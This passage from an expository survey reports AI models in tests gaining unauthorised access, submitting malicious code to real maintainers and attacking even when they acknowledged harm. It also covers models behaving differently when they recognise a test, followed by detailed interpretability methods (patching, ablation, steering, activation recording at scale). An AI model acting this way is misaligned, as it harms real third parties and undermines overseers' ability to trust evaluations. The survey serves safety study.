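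Such incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put it online. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

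These risks come from the connection to the outside world, and experimenters can reduce them by cutting or controlling it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. AISI acknowledges in its report that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour, which places responsibility on the experimenters, as Bryson and the Pope would want.

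### Replaying the incident

AISI had kept records of the runs, so it could investigate the incident by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the task while another program simulated the outside world's responses. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) aimed to find out how alignment failures contributed to the incident. A model is aligned, as the term is used here, if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

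During a long task, the software periodically replaces the agent's history with a written summary to save space. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the situation.

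After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued with the task, it still attacked, in every sample even after 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

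Anthropic ran its own replays, and the results seem to conflict with this. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself 2% of the time, and 5% of the time with edits showing that the developers were real. Timing may explain most of the conflict, since AISI made its edits when the model was already about to submit the code. The type of edit may matter too, since Anthropic changed what looked like the model's own thoughts, while AISI changed a summary of the facts.

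Neither team could have learned this from the original incident alone. They restarted the model at the same moment with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human offender, and doing so put nobody at risk. But the method only works if the model behaves the same way in the simulation as it would outside it.

### Models that recognise a test

People behave differently when they know that someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) compared electronic counts from soap and sanitiser dispensers in a hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Participants may also guess an experiment's purpose from cues, which the psychologist Martin Orne called demand characteristics, and try to help.

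A language model can pick up such cues from the text it is given, like an implausible company name or a website that responds oddly. The cues change its activations, which can change what it writes, and this does not require awareness in the human sense. Recognising a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it identifies the test as a check on its conduct, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

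AISI encountered both problems when it built 100 fully simulated scenarios similar to the July incident and tested eight models in them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and how often its written reasoning included the claim that its command results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
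|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But the model was usually right that nothing it did was real, and it might have acted differently on the live internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks still broke the rules of the task. The July incident, in which Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated, is a reason to take the attacks seriously. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly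 invalid arguments they found were for the maintainer not being real.

Anthropic's newer models had low attack rates, but they also considered the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations predict lower attack rates, so we can't tell from the rates alone which is right.

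A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, have detected such cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of simulated tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the internal evidence linked recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

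Researchers can address this in a way psychologists can't, by finding the activity that accompanies recognition of a test, suppressing it and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The suppression may disturb other things the model is doing, so researchers need to compare it with suppressing unrelated activity. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the 43% should lower their confidence in the other results, but not by how much.

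More realistic tests would also help, but they rely on deceiving the model, and deception can undermine later experiments. Experimental economists generally forbid lying to participants because they fear participants will stop believing experimenters. A network reloaded from its file retains nothing from earlier tests, but developers may train its successors on text that describes those tests. A model that has learned to expect staged situations may then mistake a real situation for a test. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and to act as though the consequences may be real.

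## How experiments on a network are carried out

In most experiments on a network's internals, the experimenter interrupts a forward pass, changes some numbers and lets the calculation continue. An experimenter has to do this, for example, to suppress the activity that occurs when a network recognizes a test. Experiments differ in which numbers the experimenter changes and what replaces them. Researchers developed the main methods before 2025, and much of the work since has examined when these methods give misleading results.

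### Three neurons that turn "truth" into "lie"

The software that runs a language model calls its layers one after another. A researcher can attach a hook, a short function that the software calls each time it reaches a chosen layer. The hook receives the numbers computed so far. If it only copies them, the researcher gets a recording and the output doesn't change. If it overwrites some of them, every later step uses the new values.

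*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduces software for such experiments, describes using a hook to reverse the meaning of an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Given the text "The truth is the", the model normally continues with "truth". The hook acts in layer 16, after the layer has computed its neurons' activations and before it multiplies them by the outgoing weights. At the last token, the hook sets the activations of neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10, so the layer adds ten times each neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream instead of the three neurons' usual contributions. The later layers run normally on the altered stream, and the model's top prediction becomes "lie". Removing the hook restores the original behaviour.

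Forcing the three neurons to 10 is enough to change this prediction, but that doesn't prove that the neurons represent falsehood, or that the model uses them when it writes a false sentence unprompted. To find out, a researcher could record the neurons' activations on many texts to see whether they ever reach 10, and in which texts. The researcher could also force three randomly chosen neurons to 10 for comparison, and switch off the original three in a text where the model already predicts "lie".

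### Switching parts off

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what the network does without it. Holding the second neuron of the exclusive-or network at zero was an ablation. In a large model, zero is often a poor choice, because a component may never output zero in normal use, and the later layers then receive an input unlike those they were trained on. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares zero ablation with two alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the output from a different text.

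These replacements can remove very different amounts of information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the difference in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between them, then setting the neuron to v while the model reads the first statement gives a dose of

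λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 puts it midway between its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. An experimenter might set the activation to zero to silence the neuron, but this gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2, which is a strong signal, further toward "false" than the false statement itself produces.

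Mean ablation comes close to the midpoint on average, but not for every pair. Where the two activations are nearly equal, the formula divides by a small number and the dose becomes large. With resampling, the dose depends on which text supplied the replacement. Two studies that ablate the same neuron can therefore produce different estimates of its importance because they used different doses.

### Copying activations between runs

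Activation patching replaces part of one run of a model with the same part of another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean run) and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted run), but replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carried information about which landmark the text named.

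Most patches only shift the probabilities, so researchers measure the shift with logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The usual measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised patching effect compares the shift with the whole distance between the two runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch. The effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so this component alone restores three quarters of the preference for Paris. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a negative effect means it moved the answer further toward Rome. The effect can also be greater than 1.

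Patching in the opposite direction can give a different result. Suppose two attention heads both deliver the landmark's location and either one is enough. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run restores "Paris", but copying it from the corrupted run into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still delivers the location. If the model needs both heads, the first experiment doesn't restore "Paris", but the second makes the model's answer wrong. Researchers who run only one of these experiments can miss important components.

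The two texts should match closely, ideally token for token, so that the patch changes only what the researcher wants to study. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for such experiments, much of this research has stayed on a few standard tasks because good pairs are hard to construct in practice. The best known task uses unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", for example, the model should answer "Anna". GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, gives the right name a score 3.5 logits higher on average than the wrong name, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task. The circuit finds the repeated name and suppresses it, leaving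 the other name as the answer.

### Estimating 120,000 patches at once

A model with 80 layers has 120,000 places to patch the residual stream in a text of 1,500 tokens, and each patch needs its own forward pass. At half a second per pass, testing them all takes almost 17 hours for a single pair of texts. A patch can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens, so reusing their stored results saves about three quarters of the computation. Each pair still takes around four hours, and a typical experiment averages over many pairs.

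Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all 120,000 effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher runs the model on both texts, stores the activations, and then computes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation in the corrupted run. At each place, the estimated change in the logit difference is

estimate = sum of gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

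where the sum runs over all the numbers in the stream at that place. For a stream of just two numbers, with gradients of 0.5 and −2 and activation differences of 4 and −1, the estimate is 0.5 × 4 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. In the Paris example, where the two runs are 8 apart, that would be a normalised effect of 0.5. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as three to six forward passes.

The estimate treats all computation after the patch as linear, so it fails when the network's response is nonlinear. *AtP* (2024) showed that attention is a common cause. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first token scores 8 higher, which gives it 99.97% of the attention. A patch that lowers this score by 10 would reduce the token's share to 12%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.3 percentage points, because the share hardly responds to small changes at the starting point.

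Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components of each task was 19.8% of the range of true effects on the task with the two names and 53.2% on a task about facts. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates were typically about twice the true effect and correlated with it only weakly.

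Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of that response. If δ is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Software can compute the second term with one more backward pass, without writing out H. This reduced the error on the names task in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On the facts task, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In one small model, Pythia-410M, the single-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. Exact patching is therefore still needed for any component that an explanation relies on. Attribution patching is most useful for deciding which components to test.

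### Steering, weight edits and optimised inputs

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original stream, v is a direction and α sets the strength. A simple way to find v is to average the stream over texts with some property and subtract its average over texts without that property. If the averages are (3, 1) for polite texts and (1, 2) for rude ones, the direction is (2, −1). Adding it should make the model's output more polite, and a negative α should do the opposite. Steering tests whether a direction can influence behaviour, but does not show that the model normally uses that direction. At high strengths, the stream may also take values that no text would produce.

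Steering has so far been less effective at controlling models than its simplicity suggests. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared steering methods on two Gemma models and found that prompting for the desired behaviour worked better than any of them. But researchers can steer a model against its instructions or without leaving any trace in the text, which they need to do when they want to suppress its recognition that it is being tested.

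Editing weights makes a change permanent. A common method, the rank-one edit, replaces a layer's table of weights W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an input h, the edited layer outputs its original result plus u multiplied by the match between v and h. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an editor chooses v to match the layer's input when the text mentions the tower, and u to push the answer toward Rome. Other inputs match v weakly, so their outputs should change little. In a layer with 40,000 neurons and a stream 10,000 numbers wide, the edit changes up to 400 million weights, though u and v together contain only 50,000 numbers. The change often fails to carry over to related facts, such as which country the Eiffel Tower would now be in.

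Researchers can also keep the network fixed and optimise its input, as they do to produce images that activate a neuron. Each small step follows the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the input. The second neuron of the exclusive-or network has an activation of 0.5 for inputs of 1 and 0.5. Its gradient is 1 for each input, so a step of 0.1 gives inputs of 1.1 and 0.6 and an activation of 0.7. Without a limit, the inputs would keep growing, which is one reason researchers constrain the images they produce this way. The procedure cannot start from inputs of 0 and 0, because the neuron is inactive there and its gradient is zero.

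For text, gradients can only indicate which tokens might be worth swapping, and researchers must check each candidate swap with a forward pass. Researchers use optimised inputs to study single neurons, but according to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, they also discovered adversarial examples with them. These are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

### When other parts compensate

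When a component is ablated, other components can compensate and hide its importance, an effect known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding any influence through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, the rest of the network has offset the other 0.3. They ablated every head in Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the network partly offset the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount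 of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair happens because the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its final scores. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this might account for 30% of the repair. They thought the rest probably had no single explanation.

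Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on in response when an ablation removes a neuron's signal. Suppose a later neuron always counteracts an earlier one in proportion to the earlier neuron's signal, and normally lowers the correct answer's logit by 2. Removing the earlier neuron's signal also removes this opposition, which adds 2 back to the logit. The later neuron therefore seems to compensate for the loss if an experimenter only compares the model before and after the ablation.

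To distinguish the two accounts, they varied the dose. As the signal falls, constant opposition should weaken steadily, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal drops below some level. They fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the line at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the earlier signal. The final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked, perhaps because swapping a neuron's value need not shrink the stream the way deleting a head does.

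This is good evidence against a backup that becomes active only after a failure, at least on the task studied. But that task was a true-or-false judgement read from a single token, and the components selected were ones whose outputs were linked to words for truth and falsehood. Longer answers may involve other kinds of compensation. Either way, ablation underestimates a component's contribution when removing the component also removes effects that opposed it.

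### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Concepts often correspond to directions in a network's activations rather than to single neurons, so researchers also patch one direction at a time. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can succeed for the wrong reason, using a network with one input x and three neurons. The first and third neurons copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is

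y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so it always equals x. The third neuron does all the work. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never does in normal use.

Patching a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the third neuron. The first neuron's activation differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into activation of the second neuron. Anyone who judged by the output alone would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network, but the third neuron does this, and the direction does not include it.

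Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where they trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to carry the order of the two names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations can't affect the output. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

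The same mechanism may explain why rank-one weight edits can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad because it also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The toy network gives their objection some support, because its three neurons are only one way of describing its activations, and in a rotated description the suspicious direction looks like the one that determines the output.

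In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a test that doesn't depend on settling this. They prove that if the network's response is roughly linear, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the toy network, patching all three neurons raises the output by 4. Patching either the misleading direction or the third neuron alone also raises it by 4, while patching the remaining direction, the first neuron minus the second, lowers it by 4.

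Researchers often train a direction to change the output as much as possible, which makes its effect more likely to exceed that of replacing the whole state. In a test with film reviews on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A trained direction that outperforms the whole state therefore reflects its training more than the network. Comparing the two effects takes one extra patch, and researchers should report the comparison with every learned direction.

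### How the methods compare

Until 2025, most new methods came with their own tests, so it was hard to tell which worked best. *MIB* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find circuits in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The models' tasks are to choose which of two names completes a sentence, do two-digit arithmetic, and answer simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

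To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a different text and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. The formula has the same form as the patching effect. With m for the logit difference, it is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A method must supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The table shows the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across these sizes, as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). A perfect score is zero. All columns except the first are for Llama-3.1-8B.

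| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching with a matched text | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

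Using a matched text instead of average activations improved every score. Averaging the gradients at several points between the two inputs takes more compute, but it made little difference on the easier tasks and worsened the scores on two of the harder ones.

Exact patching doesn't always find the best circuit either. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for doing the task well, it scored highest on the names task in GPT-2, with 2.30 against 1.85 for attribution patching with averaged gradients and 1.20 for standard attribution patching. But in Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored 1.21 and the averaged version scored 1.63. This can happen because exact patching measures each connection separately, while a circuit's parts have to work together.

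*MIB* also tests methods for finding a concept within a component's activations. Directions trained on the model's output did best, and the entries of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Tanyel and Ayvaz's work is a reason for some caution about the success of the trained directions, since the benchmark scores interventions by whether they produce the intended answer, which those directions are trained to do. The sparse autoencoder result is more surprising, because researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate concepts that neurons mix together.

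The 2025 shared task invited other teams to improve on these scores. One team combined several methods and raised the second measure for GPT-2 to 2.43, above exact patching. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits had the best or joint best scores on the first measure for several tasks, but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

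No benchmark has clearly replaced *MIB* in 2026, and Barez and colleagues still list the lack of widely accepted standards among the field's problems. The closest to a successor is the benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). It tests how well AI agents explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together, a step that people still mostly do by hand. It builds on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to contain known circuits. These circuits are useful for testing language models, which may have memorised the published explanations of famous circuits such as the one in GPT-2.

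## Recording the activity of a model with a trillion parameters

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which fit on a single processor. Some open-weight models are now more than a hundred times larger. Researchers can record and change the same kinds of numbers in these models, but doing so is harder. The weights alone take up most of a large server's memory, a recording can fill a hundred hard drives, and the software that makes such models fast interferes with recording.

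### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes for each one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Researchers usually run smaller models at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. At that precision K3 would need

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 TB

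Moonshot released the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which brings the total down to 1.4 TB. The actual download is 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. More than half of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, in which every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale factor. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from weights that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

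Inspecting the 4-bit weights loses no information, because they are the numbers the released model computes with. Software can unpack them to 16 bits, but this adds no information and makes the file more than three times as large. There is no 16-bit original, as users in the forum thread *BF16 when?* told others who were hoping for one.

The processors that run large models (GPUs) typically have between 80 and 288 GB of memory each. K3 needs 20 of the 80 GB processors just to hold its weights at 4 bits, and would need 70 at 16 bits. The model card lists one compatible Dell server, whose eight processors have about 2.3 TB in total, enough to hold the released weights with 0.7 TB left over. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficiency.

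K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

### How large a recording gets

The size of a recording is a product too:

size = tokens × width × layers × sites × bytes per number

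The width is the number of entries in each recorded vector. The sites are the points in each layer where the researcher records activity, such as the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream after the layer.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, work through a case with 1,500 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. At 2 bytes per number, one site takes

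1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 1 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

and all three sites take 5.9 GB. A model of that shape has about 70 billion parameters, so its weights take 140 GB at the same precision. The recording is a small addition.

Recordings become large when researchers need many texts. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* puts the requirement for a model this size in the billions. The company recorded one layer for 3 billion tokens. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so at 2 bytes per number the recording should take 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression, which is plausible. Recording the stream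 after all 61 layers would take 2.6 PB (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), or about 2 PB with the same compression.

| Recording (one site, uncompressed) | Tokens | Width | Layers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues' example | 1,500 | 8,192 | 80 | 1.97 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 3 billion | 7,168 | 1 | 43 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, all layers | 3 billion | 7,168 | 61 | 2.6 PB |
| Kimi K3, one text of maximum length | 1,048,576 | 7,168 | 93 | 1.4 TB |

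A single text of the maximum length would produce a recording almost as large as K3's weight file. A large company can store much more. Google DeepMind stored about 110 PB of data to produce *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Why fast serving software obstructs recording

Large models run on serving engines, programs that handle requests from many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are two leading open-source engines. These engines are fast partly because they rearrange the calculation, so a hook that works on a small model may capture part of a number, the wrong number or nothing.

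**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's weights across several processors that compute it together. Suppose one processor holds the exclusive-or network's first neuron and another holds its second. When both inputs are 1, the first processor contributes 2 and the second contributes −2, and the network outputs their sum, 0. A hook that runs before the addition records an incomplete result on each processor, while one that runs afterwards records the same complete result on both, so the researcher has to discard the duplicate. Goodfire's setup ran K2 Thinking on eight processors, so a hook after the addition would have recorded eight copies.

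**Merged batches and split prompts** scramble the order of the tokens. An engine combines tokens from different requests into one list and chooses a new mix for every forward pass. It also splits long prompts across several passes. In the pass below, the model generates the next token for requests A and C while it processes part of request B's prompt.

| Row in the batch | Request | Tokens already processed | Token in this row |
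|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 41st |
| 2 | B | 8 | 9th |
| 3 | B | 8 | 10th |
| 4 | B | 8 | 11th |
| 5 | C | 12 | 13th |

By the next pass, A may have finished and a new request may have taken its row. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that recomputes these assignments for every pass. To find which token a row holds, the software adds the row's place among its request's rows to the number of that request's tokens already processed. Row 4 is B's third row, and 8 of B's tokens have already been processed, so it holds token 8 + 3 = 11. Without this step, a researcher would have exact activations but wouldn't know which tokens they belonged to.

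**Cached attention states** save the engine from repeating work. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay the same once computed. The engine stores them, so the model processes only the newest token as it writes. The engine discards the token's other activations as it goes, so a researcher has to record them at the time or run the text again. Engines can also share stored keys and values between requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. The model then skips the shared tokens, so their activations are missing from the recording. Sharing also interferes with interventions, because keys and values from an ordinary run are wrong for a run in which the researcher steers the model from the first token. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system for recording and steering inside vLLM, but the system can't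 yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached beginning.

Engines don't store the shares of attention that heads assign to earlier tokens. There is one share for every pair of tokens, so for a text of K3's maximum length, each head computes about 550 billion shares, or 1.1 TB at 2 bytes each. K3 computes these shares in 24 layers with 96 heads each, so a complete record for one text would take about 2.5 PB. In the other 69 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the model carries information forward in a state of fixed size, so a researcher would have to record that state instead.

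Blum and colleagues changed the attention calculation to keep only the shares above a chosen threshold. A head computes a positive number for each earlier token, and the token's share is that number divided by the total. Suppose the numbers arrive as 6, 2 and 12, and the threshold is 0.2. When the 2 arrives, its share is 2 / 8 = 0.25, so the program keeps it for now. The 12 then raises the total to 20, which lowers the second token's share to 0.1, and the program drops it at the end. Shares can only fall as the total grows, so the program can safely discard any that are below the threshold when they arrive. With a threshold of 0.01, each head keeps at most 100 shares per token, since all the shares add up to 1.

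In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens, this method reduced throughput by 5.2%, while computing the shares a second time reduced it by 19.9%. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents another solution, software developed at IBM that saves the queries and keys of selected heads and calculates the shares from them later.

**Pre-recorded execution graphs** can leave a recording of the model's activity empty. Normally, the server's main processor launches each step on the GPU separately. To save time, engines capture the whole sequence once and replay it, with sizes and memory addresses fixed. An ordinary hook runs on the main processor, so the replay skips it.

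Researchers can turn off the replay, but the model then runs more slowly. In Blum and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering one layer with NNsight, the software used in the "truth" and "lie" experiment, increased the time per token by 154% compared with plain vLLM. Doing so with TransformerLens, another research library, increased it by 443%. Blum and colleagues' system, which makes the intervention one of the pre-recorded steps, increased it by 1.2%. Ko and colleagues also build recording and steering into the graph.

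These figures come from the developers of one of the competing tools and may soon be out of date. *vLLM-Lens*, a post about another such tool, reports that the tool ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM, and that a new version of NNsight was roughly as fast on a single server. The tests ran on the cluster that the tool's developers had used to optimise it. The tool is also less flexible, because users have to edit its source code to add new kinds of hook, according to its download page, PyPI's *vLLM-lens*.

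In a **mixture-of-experts** model, different tokens use different neurons. In K2 Thinking, 60 of the 61 layers have 384 experts with 2,048 neurons each, or 47 million neurons in total. Each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, plus one shared expert that every token uses, so only about a million neurons have an activation for that token. A recording of neurons must therefore include which experts processed each token. It also needs more text, because if the model uses all experts equally, each one processes one token in 48, and collecting 1,000 examples from one expert takes about 48,000 tokens. In large installations, the experts may also be on different processors, and the engine sorts the tokens by expert before sending them.

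Recording the residual stream avoids most of this trouble, because the stream has the same width whichever experts contributed to it. But a hook can still return the wrong numbers. For models of the Llama family, vLLM postpones a layer's last addition to the stream until the next layer begins. If one entry of the stream is 10 and the feed-forward part adds 2, a simple hook records 2 instead of 12. The program doesn't report an error, and the result looks like any other list of activations. Khatri guards against this by running small test models in both vLLM and a simpler program, and requiring the recordings to agree to within 0.1%.

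K3 uses attention residuals, so its layers also draw directly on much earlier layers. An intervention on the residual stream after one layer may therefore miss some of what it is supposed to change.

### Three billion tokens in six hours

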